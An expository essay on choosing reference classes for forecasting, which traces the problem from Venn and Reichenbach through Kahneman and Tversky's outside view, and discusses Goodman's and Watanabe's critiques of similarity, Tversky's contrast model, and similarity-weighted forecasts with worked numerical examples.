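# Choosing a reference class as a judgment of similarity

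## What is a reference class, and why can one case belong to many?

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes someone uses to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case. For example, an insurer might set a premium from the death rate among people of the same age, and an engineer might estimate the cost of a bridge from what earlier bridges cost. Forecasters call this the outside view, or reference class forecasting, and many recommend it as a remedy for optimistic plans. It appeals to them partly because counting past outcomes seems to leave little room for their own opinions. Critics answer that somebody first has to decide which past cases are like the new one. In their view, that decision is already an analogy, and the resulting frequency is no more neutral than an argument from one chosen precedent. The dispute matters most for events with few obvious predecessors,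 such as the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence, but philosophers of probability have argued about its central difficulty since the 1860s.

### Kahneman's curriculum team

The standard illustration of the outside view is a story about a textbook. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls asking each member to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

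Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's specialist in curriculum development, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, but he now remembered that about 40% of those teams had never finished. As far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared with them, Fox rated it below average, "but not by much". The members discussed this for a few minutes and went on as before. The team finished the book eight years later, after Kahneman had left and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used it.

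The members' written estimates were an inside view, which is a forecast built from the details and causes of the particular case. They extrapolated from how many chapters they had planned and how long the first two had taken. Fox's recollections supplied an outside view, which is a forecast taken from the outcomes of a reference class. The reference class here was the set of earlier teams that had started from nothing. The base rate is the share of cases in a class that had the outcome in question, and here the base rate of failure was 40%. Single-precedent reasoning is inferring what will happen in a new case from one past case that someone judges to resemble it. Fox would have reasoned this way if he had remembered only one earlier team, which gave up in its fourth year, and had concluded that this one would give up too.

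The story is weak evidence that outside views are accurate, because the data came from one man's memory and Kahneman himself writes that the close match between forecast and outcome "was surely a fluke". It is more useful for showing where the reference class came from. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives an earlier account of the meeting, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces. In that version, Kahneman asked Fox to recall teams that had tried to develop a curriculum where none existed before, and to picture them at a stage comparable to the present one. His question had therefore already fixed the class. If he had asked about textbooks by university psychologists, or about projects for the same ministry, Fox might have given different figures or none. Nobody at the meeting raised this point, and according to the 1993 account,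 no one questioned whether the figures were relevant.

### The five-step procedure of 1977

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) turned the idea into a procedure in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They began by distinguishing two kinds of information. Singular information, or case data, is evidence about the particular case. Distributional information is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. If the task is to predict a new novel's sales, its author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional information. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people rely heavily on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and that this was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

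This error is harmful in planning. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. If a project is exposed to ten independent mishaps, each with a 10% chance, it has about a 65% chance of meeting at least one. People who imagine the plan step by step tend to miss this, but they can account for it without naming a single mishap by asking how long such projects usually take, because the durations of past projects include the delays that mishaps caused.

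The procedure assumes an expert who makes the forecast and an analyst who asks the questions:

1. Choose a reference class to which the case can meaningfully belong, and whose distribution of outcomes the expert knows or can assess with reasonable confidence.
2. Assess that distribution: the average, and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is particular to the case.
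4. Judge how well information of this sort predicts outcomes. The measure is the correlation ρ between predictions and results, which is 0 for worthless predictions and 1 for perfect ones.
5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average, keeping only the fraction ρ of the distance between them.

The last step is to calculate the forecast as m + ρ(x − m), where m is the class average and x is the intuitive estimate. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books in its category sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough estimate of ρ. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

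The steps after step 1 are close to arithmetic, but step 1 takes judgment. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the expert will usually think of several classes and have to choose among them. For the book, the candidates were other books by the same author, books on the same topic, and books of the same general type, such as hard-cover novels. The broadest class has the most cases and so allows the best estimate of the distribution, but it may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book could well fall outside the range of their results so far. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that books on the same topic might be the most appropriate class in this example, but they gave no rule for choosing it.

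In an invented example, the author's earlier books sold 10,000 copies on average, books on the topic 6,000 and hard-cover novels 4,000. If the editor's estimate stays at 12,000 and ρ at 0.6, the forecasts are 11,200, 9,600 and 8,800. If the editor's hunches are poor and ρ is only 0.2, the forecasts become 10,400, 7,200 and 5,600, and the gap between the highest and the lowest doubles. This happens because the formula can be rewritten as (1 − ρ)m + ρx, so the less the expert can tell from the case itself, the more of the forecast comes from the class average. The choice of class therefore matters most when the expert can tell little from the case, which is the situation the procedure was designed for.

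Kahneman and Tversky doubted that every problem has a reference class. They called a problem "essentially unique" when little or no relevant distributional information exists, as with predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. They wrote that the expert must then rely exclusively on singular information. In the same report, however, they argued that changing the quantity to be predicted can produce a class where there seemed to be none. The costs of developing two very different products may not be comparable, but the percentages by which the projects overran their budgets may be, since overruns reflect how realistic planners are, and planners have much in common across industries. Koller and Lovallo, later advocates writing in McKinsey Quarterly, call identifying the class the critical step, "part art and part science", and hold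 that one can find a class even for ground-breaking innovations. Their example is the computed tomography scanner, on which the music company EMI bet heavily in the 1970s with little experience of selling to hospitals.

It would be unfair to call the looseness of step 1 a hidden flaw in the 1977 report, because Kahneman and Tversky presented the whole procedure as a set of suggestions that nobody had yet systematically evaluated, and they said that consulting distributional data does not guarantee accuracy. Kahneman later defended the outside view with a similar proviso, saying that it will show roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen", but he left open what a proper choice would be.

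### John Smith goes to Madeira

The English logician John Venn had run into the same difficulty in 1866, while working out what a statement of probability could mean. He held that such statements concern the proportion of cases in a long series, so before applying one to a man called John Smith, somebody must put Smith in a series. But Smith has an indefinite number of properties, each of which makes him a member of a different class, and closer inspection only reveals more of them. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the case determines which class to use.

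One case can belong to many reference classes even in the examples that advocates use to explain the outside view. Kahneman asks the reader to guess the height of a woman who lives in New York City. The baseline is the average height of women in the city, and the reader should adjust it upward on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. But she also belongs to the class of mothers of basketball centers. A forecaster with data on that class could start there and adjust for the fact that she lives in New York. The forecaster therefore also chooses which facts define the class and which to adjust for.

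Venn thought the problem fairly mild when the classes are nested. John Smith is an animal, a man, and a man of thirty. Members of the narrower classes resemble him more closely, so it makes sense to keep narrowing as long as enough cases remain to give a stable average. Where to stop is a matter of judgment, but the only choice is how narrow to make the class. The problem is worse when two classes merely overlap. Venn imagined a John Smith who is both English and consumptive (that is, has tuberculosis) and is thinking of moving to Madeira. Living there, Venn supposed, harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten consumptives.

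Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 English people settled in Madeira and 300 were alive five years later, while of 1,000 consumptives from all countries who settled there, 800 were alive. Smith's chance of surviving is 30% by the first count and 80% by the second. Suppose also that 100 people belong to both groups, but nobody recorded their survival separately. The statistics then leave open how many of those 100 survived, and the table gives three possibilities that fit the records equally well.

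| Survivors among the consumptive English (100 people) | Survivors among the other English (900 people) | Survivors among the other consumptives (900 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 300 (33%) | 800 (89%) |
| 50 (50%) | 250 (28%) | 750 (83%) |
| 100 (100%) | 200 (22%) | 700 (78%) |

In every row the English survivors add up to 300 and the consumptive survivors to 800. Yet the survival rate among people like Smith in both respects runs from zero to certainty, and it need not lie between 30% and 80%. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, states the general point: so long as neither class rate is 0 or 1, the two rates place no constraint on the rate in the overlap. (Knowing the size of the overlap can help if it is large. With these totals it could hold at most 500 people, and in that extreme case the arithmetic forces exactly 300 survivors. A smaller overlap,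 of 200 or fewer, leaves every rate possible.)

The best-known attempt at a rule comes from Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science who defined probability as the limit of a frequency in an infinite sequence of events. Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, quotes his rule, which is to take "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Where two classes overlap, Reichenbach chose the class they have in common, so that a man of 21 with tuberculosis belongs with other tuberculous men of 21. This is good advice when the figures exist, but for Smith they do not. Neither the English nor the consumptives are the narrower class, since neither group contains the other, and there are no statistics for the class they have in common. Thorn reports that Reichenbach thought one can then only collect more data, which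 does not help Smith, who has to book his passage.

Suppose the data do turn up, but cover only four consumptive English settlers, three of whom survived. Is that 75% survival rate a better guide than an 80% rate among a thousand people? Reichenbach wrote of balancing the importance of a prediction against the reliability available, but that does not explain how to strike the balance. He also allowed forecasters to ignore properties that make no difference, such as a person's initials. Under his test, a property is irrelevant if adding it to the description of the class leaves the rate unchanged. The test is exact, but applying it to Smith's nationality requires comparing the survival rate of consumptives with that of English consumptives, and the rate for English consumptives is missing.

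Fetzer challenges the rule by arguing that any event, described fully enough, is the only member of its class. His example is the morning his car would not start. A full description includes a red 1970 Audi with a certain mileage, a wooden garage in Lexington, some mist, a cup of coffee half an hour before and a flannel overshirt. Moisture in the distributor may have mattered, and the overshirt presumably did not. But if each failure to start is in a class of its own, there are no frequencies to compare, so we can't use frequencies to tell which of the two was relevant. To stop at a broader class, we need some prior idea of which properties are worth keeping.

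Venn supplied such an idea for Madeira. He said that people forced to choose would go by the figures for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably has more to do with his health than his place of birth. He added that this choice uses knowledge from outside the two tables. That knowledge is a belief about how the disease works, and an inside view usually relies on beliefs of that kind.

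An insurance company could get by without deciding which reference class is right for Smith. Venn pointed out that it could insure him at either the rate for the English or the rate for consumptives and come out right over the long run, provided the mix of applicants stayed the same. The mix would change once consumptive English people learned that they could pay less by applying as consumptives. Both rates are true of the groups they describe, and choosing between them becomes a problem only when someone wants a probability for Smith himself.

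Thorn thinks one can do better than give up, and proposes pairing every member of one class with every member of the other, keeping only the pairs whose two members had the same outcome, and finding the share of those pairs in which both survived. If the classes' survival rates are r₁ and r₂, that share is r₁r₂ / [r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)]. In Thorn's own example, a resident of an apartment building belongs to one group in which 60% own cars and another in which 40% do, and the formula gives 50%. For Smith, it gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. Pairing is meant to produce a class more specific than either original, so that the preference for specific classes supports the result.

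The formula is attractive because it treats evenly balanced evidence evenly, but it takes one half as the neutral point, so two classes with survival rates of 80% each combine to 94%. That is reasonable if each 80% is a separate sign of good health in a place where half the settlers die. It is wrong if everyone in Madeira has an 80% chance of survival and neither property makes any difference. To tell which situation applies, we need to know how the classes relate to the wider population and to each other. The formula also doesn't choose the two classes, and Smith belongs to others, since he is thirty, a poor sailor, and perhaps a smoker.

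Statistical methods that learn from large numbers of predictions can reduce the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue for such methods in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, but concede that the methods cannot solve the problem for one individual.

### Whether another theory of probability avoids the problem

The difficulty can look like a defect of Reichenbach's theory. If probability is a frequency, then only classes and sequences have probabilities, and talk of Smith's own chances is what Reichenbach called "an elliptical mode of speech". He accepted that the number we use for a single case therefore depends on what we know. The death rate among men of 21 is a fact of nature, but using it to stand in for one man's prospects is a decision, and someone with better tables would decide differently.

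Many philosophers took this as a reason to drop the frequency theory. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that dropping it does not help much, and he distinguished a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is that Smith seems to have several probabilities of survival at once, which is awkward if there ought to be only one. Hájek answers that survival has no probability on its own, because probability relates an outcome to a condition. The probability of survival is 30% given that the settler is English and 80% given that the settler is consumptive. These figures are compatible, just as a town can be ten miles from one port and fifty from another. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains, which is to determine which of these conditional probabilities Smith should act on when he decides whether to sail.

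He also argues that the problem remains for nearly everyone. The classical theory, which goes back to Laplace, equates probability with the share of equally possible cases that are favorable, so someone has to decide how to divide the possibilities into equal cases. On the logical theory, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed, probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence used. Carnap said to use all of it. But Hájek (2023) remarks in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that all the evidence relevant to the case would likewise fix the right reference class, and that it is unclear how to tell what is relevant without already having some probabilities. The propensity theory treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. Fetzer prefers it because it allows for a difference between causes and mere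 correlates, such as the moisture and the shirt. But anyone using the theory must still say which features of Smith's circumstances make up the set-up.

Subjectivists hold that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs will do, there is no reference class problem, since Smith may believe what he likes about Madeira. But Hájek argues that it is then unclear why anyone should let such probabilities guide their decisions. If beliefs ought to follow known frequencies, Smith has to ask which frequency, and the reference class problem returns. The same debate has taken place in medicine over what a trial result means for an individual patient. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) replies to a proposal that doctors should read probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan objects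 that this mistakes the real issue, which is deciding which objective considerations bear on the judgment about an individual.

### Three strengths of the claim

Kahneman and Lovallo define the outside view partly by similarity. In a passage that the blog post *Beware the Inside View* quotes at length, they write that it relies on the statistics of cases "chosen to be similar in relevant respects to the present one". They also observed that doctors and lawyers often refuse to apply statistics to the case before them, objecting that this is a "crude analogy" from cases that are only superficially alike. Kahneman and Lovallo regarded that refusal as a symptom of the preference for inside views, but the critics discussed here think the objection has some merit.

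Their argument needs one more term. A similarity measure is a rule, stated or tacit, that determines how alike two cases are by selecting features and giving them weights. Venn used a tacit one when he ranked lungs above birthplace (whether any such measure could be neutral is a separate matter). With that in hand, the claim comes in three strengths, and a person can accept a weaker version while rejecting the ones that follow it:

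1. Choosing a reference class requires a judgment of similarity. Whoever counts earlier curriculum teams, or consumptives in Madeira, has decided that these cases resemble the new one in the respects that matter.
2. That judgment is of the same kind as the one in an analogy. Deciding that forty past projects are enough like the present one to count is the same sort of act as deciding that one of them is, and it answers to the same reasons and the same objections.
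3. The outside view is therefore no more neutral than a single precedent. A forecaster who reports a base rate of 40% has no better claim to have kept personal opinion out of the forecast than one who points to a single failed project and predicts another failure.

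## Is there a neutral measure of how similar two cases are?

A neutral measure of similarity would rank cases the same way no matter who used it, without relying on the user's opinions about which features matter. If such a measure existed, the critics' claim would matter much less. Choosing a reference class would still involve judging that past cases resemble the new one, but anyone could check that judgment, as they can check a length with a ruler. Neither logic alone nor people's ordinary sense of similarity can provide such a measure. Scientific knowledge sometimes comes close, for particular kinds of case and particular outcomes.

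### Similar in what respect?

The best-known attack on the idea is *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. He compared similarity with motion. We have to say what something moves in relation to, and we have to say in what respect two things are similar. But naming a frame of reference completes a statement about motion, whereas naming the respect makes the word "similar" unnecessary, because saying that two projects are similar in being late means only that both are late. Goodman concluded that "is similar to" works as "little more than a blank to be filled".

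Different people judge similarity by different properties. At an airport check-in, Goodman wrote, an onlooker may compare bags by shape and color, while the pilot cares more about weight and the passengers care about destination and owner. In another of his examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. Going by appearance, most people would pair the first two, which are colorless, but a thirsty person had better pair the first with the third.

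Goodman thought prediction has the same problem. Suppose we have measured a material's conductivity at several temperatures, and the points lie on a straight line. A new point on the line would be like the earlier ones, but so would a point well off it, since we can always draw some curve through all of them. The future is therefore certain to resemble the past in some way, and a forecaster needs to know in which way. Kahneman and Lovallo's definition of the outside view refers to cases "similar in relevant respects" but doesn't specify which respects are relevant.

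In the essay, Goodman imagined three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a color, but no color is common to all three. Someone who builds a reference class by asking whether each candidate resembles the cases already in it could likewise end up with cases that have no relevant feature in common. It is safer to name the feature first and then look for cases that have it, but someone still has to choose the feature.

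### Why counting shared features does not help

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that we can't measure how similar two cases are by counting all the features they share, without deciding which features matter, because every pair of things gets the same score. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, since by this count an ugly duckling resembles a swan as closely as two swans resemble each other.

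Three invented projects illustrate this: a curriculum in Israel, a curriculum in Canada and a road in Israel. We can treat every possible class of these projects as a feature that its members share. Each project is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes, including the empty one.

| Members of the class | A description that picks them out |
|---|---|
| None | Hospitals |
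| Israeli curriculum | Curriculum projects in Israel |
| Canadian curriculum | Projects in Canada |
| Israeli road | Road projects |
| Israeli curriculum, Canadian curriculum | Curriculum projects |
| Israeli curriculum, Israeli road | Projects in Israel |
| Canadian curriculum, Israeli road | Projects other than Israeli curricula |
| All three | Projects |

The two curricula share exactly two classes, "curriculum projects" and "projects". The two Israeli projects also share two, and so do the Canadian curriculum and the Israeli road, which seem to have the least in common.

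The same result holds for any number of things, n. A class that contains two particular things can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such classes, whichever two we pick. With ten projects there are 1,024 classes, and every pair shares 256 of them. (Goodman gives the same count of shared classes, but he leaves out the empty class, so his total for three things is seven.) Counting differences does not help either, because the number of classes that contain the first thing but not the second is also 2^(n−2) for every pair.

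We need a view about what causes delays before we can rule out the class "projects other than Israeli curricula." The obvious objection to the class is that only real features should count, but it is hard to say in general why this one shouldn't. If Israel's education ministry had delayed every curriculum it handled, the fact that the other two projects didn't go through the ministry would be exactly what a forecaster wanted to know about them.

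Philosophers have tried to shorten the list on more principled grounds, but Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, shows that several of these attempts fail. If we drop the features that nothing has, any two things still share exactly a third of the features that either has. If we keep only the most specific descriptions, so that each thing has a single feature of its own, no two things resemble each other at all. Blumson suggests weighting features differently, with a more specific feature counting for at least as much as any broader one it entails. "Curriculum project in Israel" would then count for at least as much as "curriculum project". This seems sensible, but it doesn't determine whether "curriculum project" should outweigh "project in Israel", since neither entails the other, and people disagree about this kind of question when they choose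 a reference class.

Watanabe proved that a measure of similarity has to favor some features over others, but it does not follow that every way of favoring them is equally good. Some writers have concluded from arguments like his that overall similarity is a hopeless notion, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Goodman thought that the importance of features shifts with context and interest, while the philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Blumson's proposal is compatible with both views.

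### How people judge similarity

Perhaps people share a tacit set of weights even if they can't state them. Psychologists used to model similarity as closeness, with each object as a point in space and similarity falling as the distance grows. Distance is the same in both directions. Amos Tversky, Kahneman's co-author on the forecasting procedure, doubted that similarity is, and Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed what he called the contrast model:

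S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

S(a,b) is the similarity of a to b, where a is the subject of the comparison and b is what it is compared to. A and B are their sets of features. A∩B contains the features they share, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f measures how much the features in a set stand out, which depends on things like intensity and familiarity. The weights θ, α and β are zero or more, and set how much the shared features add to similarity and how much the features unique to a and to b subtract from it.

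Tversky derived this form from assumptions about how people rank pairs by similarity. It covers a family of measures, from one that counts only shared features (θ is 1 and the other weights are 0) to one that counts only differences (θ is 0 and the others are 1). The model also needs a list of features. Tversky wrote that people extract a short list of relevant features from everything they know before they compare, so they still have to fill in Goodman's blank when they choose the features, before the model applies.

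When α is larger than β, features that only the subject has count for more than features that only the other case has, so similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the features North Korea and China share are worth 5, those only North Korea has are worth 1, and those only China has are worth 4. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6.

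Tversky found asymmetries of this sort among Israeli college students. When he asked 69 of them which phrase they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. In all 21 pairs he tried, most students put the less prominent country first. This might be only a habit of speech, so he had two groups of 77 students rate the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. Average ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country was the subject. In a third experiment, 32 people saw two letters flash up in turn and said whether they were the same. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard letter contained the other one, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the reverse was true. These effects are not huge, and Tversky himself thought symmetry a useful approximation in many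 settings. But if they carry over to forecasting, an obscure new project will seem more like a notorious failure than the failure does like the project.

Judgments of similarity also depend on what else is being considered. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, describe an experiment in which Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria, using two versions of the question that differed only in the third country.

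| Options offered | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% |

Tversky's explanation was that people give more weight to features that help them sort the options into groups. With Poland on the list, the natural division was between communist and non-communist countries, which put Austria with Sweden. Replacing Poland with Norway made the natural division geographical, which put Austria with Hungary. Part of the swing may have occurred because Norway took answers from Sweden, as similar candidates split a vote. The remaining answers must have gone to Poland (15%) in the first list and Norway (26%) in the second, so the share of people who chose a communist country rose only from 51% to 60%. Either way, replacing one option changed the most common answer, although Austria, Sweden and Hungary stayed the same.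 A forecaster who lists candidate precedents and picks the closest could be open to the same influence.

### Whether comparing fixes the respects

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner took Goodman's criticism seriously. They agreed that similarity is flexible, "even disturbingly flexible", but denied that this makes it empty. In their view, the respects in which two things are similar often come from the act of comparing them, because the things themselves help to determine which features come to mind. For example, someone who compares England with the United States may think of England's soccer team and then recall that the United States has played in the World Cup too. The person may also think of basketball in the United States and infer that the English probably play it as well.

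They argued that this process has rules. To compare two things, people must first work out which part of one corresponds to which part of the other, and they prefer matches that are consistent with one another. "An atom is like the solar system" makes sense because electrons and planets play corresponding roles, and few people who hear it consider whether atoms are hot and yellow like the sun. Context also affects the result in an orderly way. In an experiment by Lawrence Barsalou, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the experimenter had mentioned pets.

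Medin and colleagues also thought that Goodman had missed a reason to talk about similarity at all. We can call two things similar before we have found out everything they share, and if they are alike in many respects, what we know about one may well hold for the other. Little follows from their being alike in a single named respect. This is also a fair defense of reference classes. Forecasters who call forty earlier projects similar to theirs usually mean more than that all forty were software projects. They expect the resemblance to extend to things they have not checked, such as how often the client changed its mind.

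The reply refutes the idea that anyone can call anything similar to anything and be understood, but it is less help to someone who wants a neutral measure. Rules about how minds compare things explain why people tend to agree, but people who agree may all be giving weight to a feature that is irrelevant to the outcome. Training also changes the weights. Medin and colleagues cite a study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser in which novices sorted physics problems by surface features and experts sorted them by the principles needed to solve them. The experts' sorting is better for solving the problems because those principles are correct, which is a fact about physics, not about how people judge similarity. The psychological work does support the critics on a related point. Gentner and Markman (1997) summarize it as "similarity is like analogy", meaning that people use the same process for both kinds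 of comparison. That doesn't settle whether the two need the same justification.

### What science can settle

The physics example suggests, against Goodman, that some features matter more than others regardless of anyone's interests, and that science finds out which. Philosophers express this idea in terms of natural kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes as groupings that reflect the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. The chemical elements are the standard example. If nature is already divided into kinds, a forecaster could use those kinds as reference classes.

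In "Natural Kinds" (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine observed that we can explain similarity by kinds, since two things are more alike the more kinds they both belong to. We can also try to explain kinds by similarity, since a kind seems to be a set of things sufficiently like a typical member. Quine regarded the two as versions of a single notion, so neither provides an independent basis for the other. Defending a reference class by saying that its members are "the same kind of thing" therefore restates the judgment that they are similar without giving a separate reason for it.

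Quine thought that the judgment could improve. He held that a standard of similarity is "in some sense innate" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*), because a creature that found everything equally alike could never learn from experience. He added that natural selection presumably explains why this standard fits the regularities of nature as well as it does, and that people revise it as they grow up and again as they take up science (reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). An untrained observer finds a marsupial mouse more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but a zoologist who knows its ancestry judges it more like the kangaroo.

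The objection largely succeeds in chemistry. To predict the melting point of a new sample of pure gallium, a chemist needs to consider the atomic number and the pressure, but not who owns the sample or what day of the week it is. Every competent chemist would choose the same reference class, and one well-measured sample would serve almost as well as a hundred. The same is true of choosing a reference class for tosses of an ordinary coin. Mechanics gives us good reason to ignore the date and the tosser's mood, and to expect that small, uncontrolled differences in speed and spin will decide the result. A forecaster still relies on a similarity measure in these cases, but well-tested theory supports it and no informed person disputes it.

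Even here the right weights depend on the outcome we are predicting. White phosphorus can catch fire in air at slightly above room temperature, while red phosphorus needs far more heat. They are the same element, so for predicting fires the arrangement of the atoms matters as well as the atomic number. Similarly, coin tosses by hand are a poor reference class for tosses by a machine that launches the coin the same way each time and can make it land heads almost every time. Goodman made the same point about experiments when he said that we need at least part of a theory before we can tell whether we have repeated an experiment.

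The objection is harder to extend to technologies. Suppose a government wants to forecast how quickly households will install heat pumps. A heat pump works on the same cycle as a refrigerator, so an engineer predicting its efficiency has excellent grounds for grouping the two, but those grounds have little to do with how fast people buy them. A refrigerator plugs into the wall, while a heat pump may require weeks of building work and new radiators, which makes it more like central heating. If subsidies drive most purchases, it may be more like rooftop solar panels. Forecasters could disagree about which comparison to use without being mistaken about any of the four devices. To settle the disagreement, they would need a well-supported account of what makes households adopt such technologies, and a reason to think it applies to heat pumps in this decade.

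That requirement is demanding, but it is weaker than requiring a natural kind. *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* gives the counterexample of a factory that stamps out perfect copies of some article. Their similarity isn't enough to make them a natural kind, but they would make a very good reference class for predicting how long the next copy will last. Insurers also do well with classes such as drivers under 25, which no one would call a natural kind. A forecaster needs a dependable connection between the features that define the class and the outcome. Kahneman and Tversky relied on such a connection, the optimism of planners, when they argued for comparing cost overruns across industries.

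Another difficulty is that categories of historical events may not last. Biologists disagree about how to define a species, partly because species evolve, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It is hard to tell when a new species has replaced its ancestor. Revolutions and financial panics change much faster than species, and the people involved have often read about earlier ones. Scientists also give up categories that do not support prediction or explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the four humors and hysteria as examples. A label such as "revolution" has to support prediction or explanation too before a base rate for revolutions deserves much trust. It may do so for one outcome, such as whether the old ruler goes into exile, but not for another.

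Venn's grouping of consumptives later gained scientific support. When he gave John Smith's consumption more weight than his birthplace in 1866, he relied on a sensible guess about a disease that doctors knew mainly by its symptoms. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes it. Doctors could then tell tuberculosis from other wasting diseases of the lungs, and they had a much better reason to group its victims together. They still could not tell from this alone how an English patient would fare in Madeira. People who sort revolutions or inventions into classes are mostly in Venn's position, with a plausible guess about which features matter but no discovery like Koch's to support it.

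## Is counting cases in a class the same calculation as reasoning from one precedent?

Counting cases in a class and reasoning from one precedent are the same calculation up to a point. Both take a weighted average of past outcomes, and they differ only in how they set the weights. Both also require a similarity measure first, as the weakest version of the critics' claim holds. But this average represents each past case only by its outcome and weight, and people who argue from a precedent often know much more about the case.

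### The common formula

Let y(i) be the outcome of past case i, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Let s(x,i) be the similarity of case i to the new case x. The forecast is

Σ s(x,i)·y(i) / Σ s(x,i)

where Σ means adding up over all the past cases. This is the weight of the cases in which the event happened, as a share of the total weight.

A reference class sets s to 1 for the cases inside it and 0 for the rest, so the forecast is the base rate in that class. Reasoning from one precedent puts all the weight on a single case, so the forecast is that case's outcome. Similarity-based forecasting lies between the two. It averages the outcomes of many cases and gives more weight to those more like the new one.

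In *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009) use the example of Mary, who asks her physician how likely an operation is to succeed. The physician hesitates to quote the overall success rate, because earlier patients differed from Mary in age, weight and blood pressure and had different surgeons. But if the physician counts only patients who match Mary on every point, there may be none. Weighting each patient by similarity to Mary lets the physician use all the records without treating every patient as equally relevant.

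Like Fetzer, the three economists hold that every case is unique. They conclude that coin tosses differ from Mary's operation only in degree, and that counting tosses also depends on "a judgment of similarity". They want to extend the frequency theory of probability rather than attack it, and they take the weakest version of the critics' claim for granted.

### Six projects and two measures

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its new patient-records system will be late. It has details of six past projects, and it could measure their similarity to the new one by the kind of work or by who ran the project.

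| Past project | Late? | Measure one (kind of work) | Measure two (who ran it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patient records, hospital abroad | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2. Patient records, chain of clinics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3. New wing, same hospital | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4. Car park, same hospital | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5. Kitchen, same hospital | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 6. Payment system, local bank | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

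Under measure one, the weights add up to 2.4 and the late projects account for 2.0 of that, so the forecast is 2.0 / 2.4, or 0.83. Under measure two, the late projects account for 0.6 of a total of 3.0, so the forecast is 0.20. The hospital could also form a class from the projects that score at least 0.5, or rely on the single nearest project.

| Method | Measure one | Measure two |
|---|---|---|
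| Equal weights for all six | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weights by similarity | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Class with a cut-off at 0.5 | 1.00 (both of two late) | 0.00 (none of three late) |
| Single nearest case | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, the choice of measure matters far more than the choice between a class and a precedent, partly because projects of the same sort all had the same outcome. If the clinics' system had been on time, the nearest case under measure one would still give 1.00, but the class and the weighted average would both give 0.50.

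Lowering the cut-off brings the two measures' forecasts closer together. At a cut-off of 0.25 the forecasts are 1.00 and 0.25, at 0.15 they are 0.75 and 0.40, and once the class includes all six projects both are 0.50. Widening the class adds cases that are less similar, as it did with the editor's books. Even when both forecasts are 0.50, they depend on a judgment of similarity, because somebody picked these six projects and gave every other project a weight of zero.

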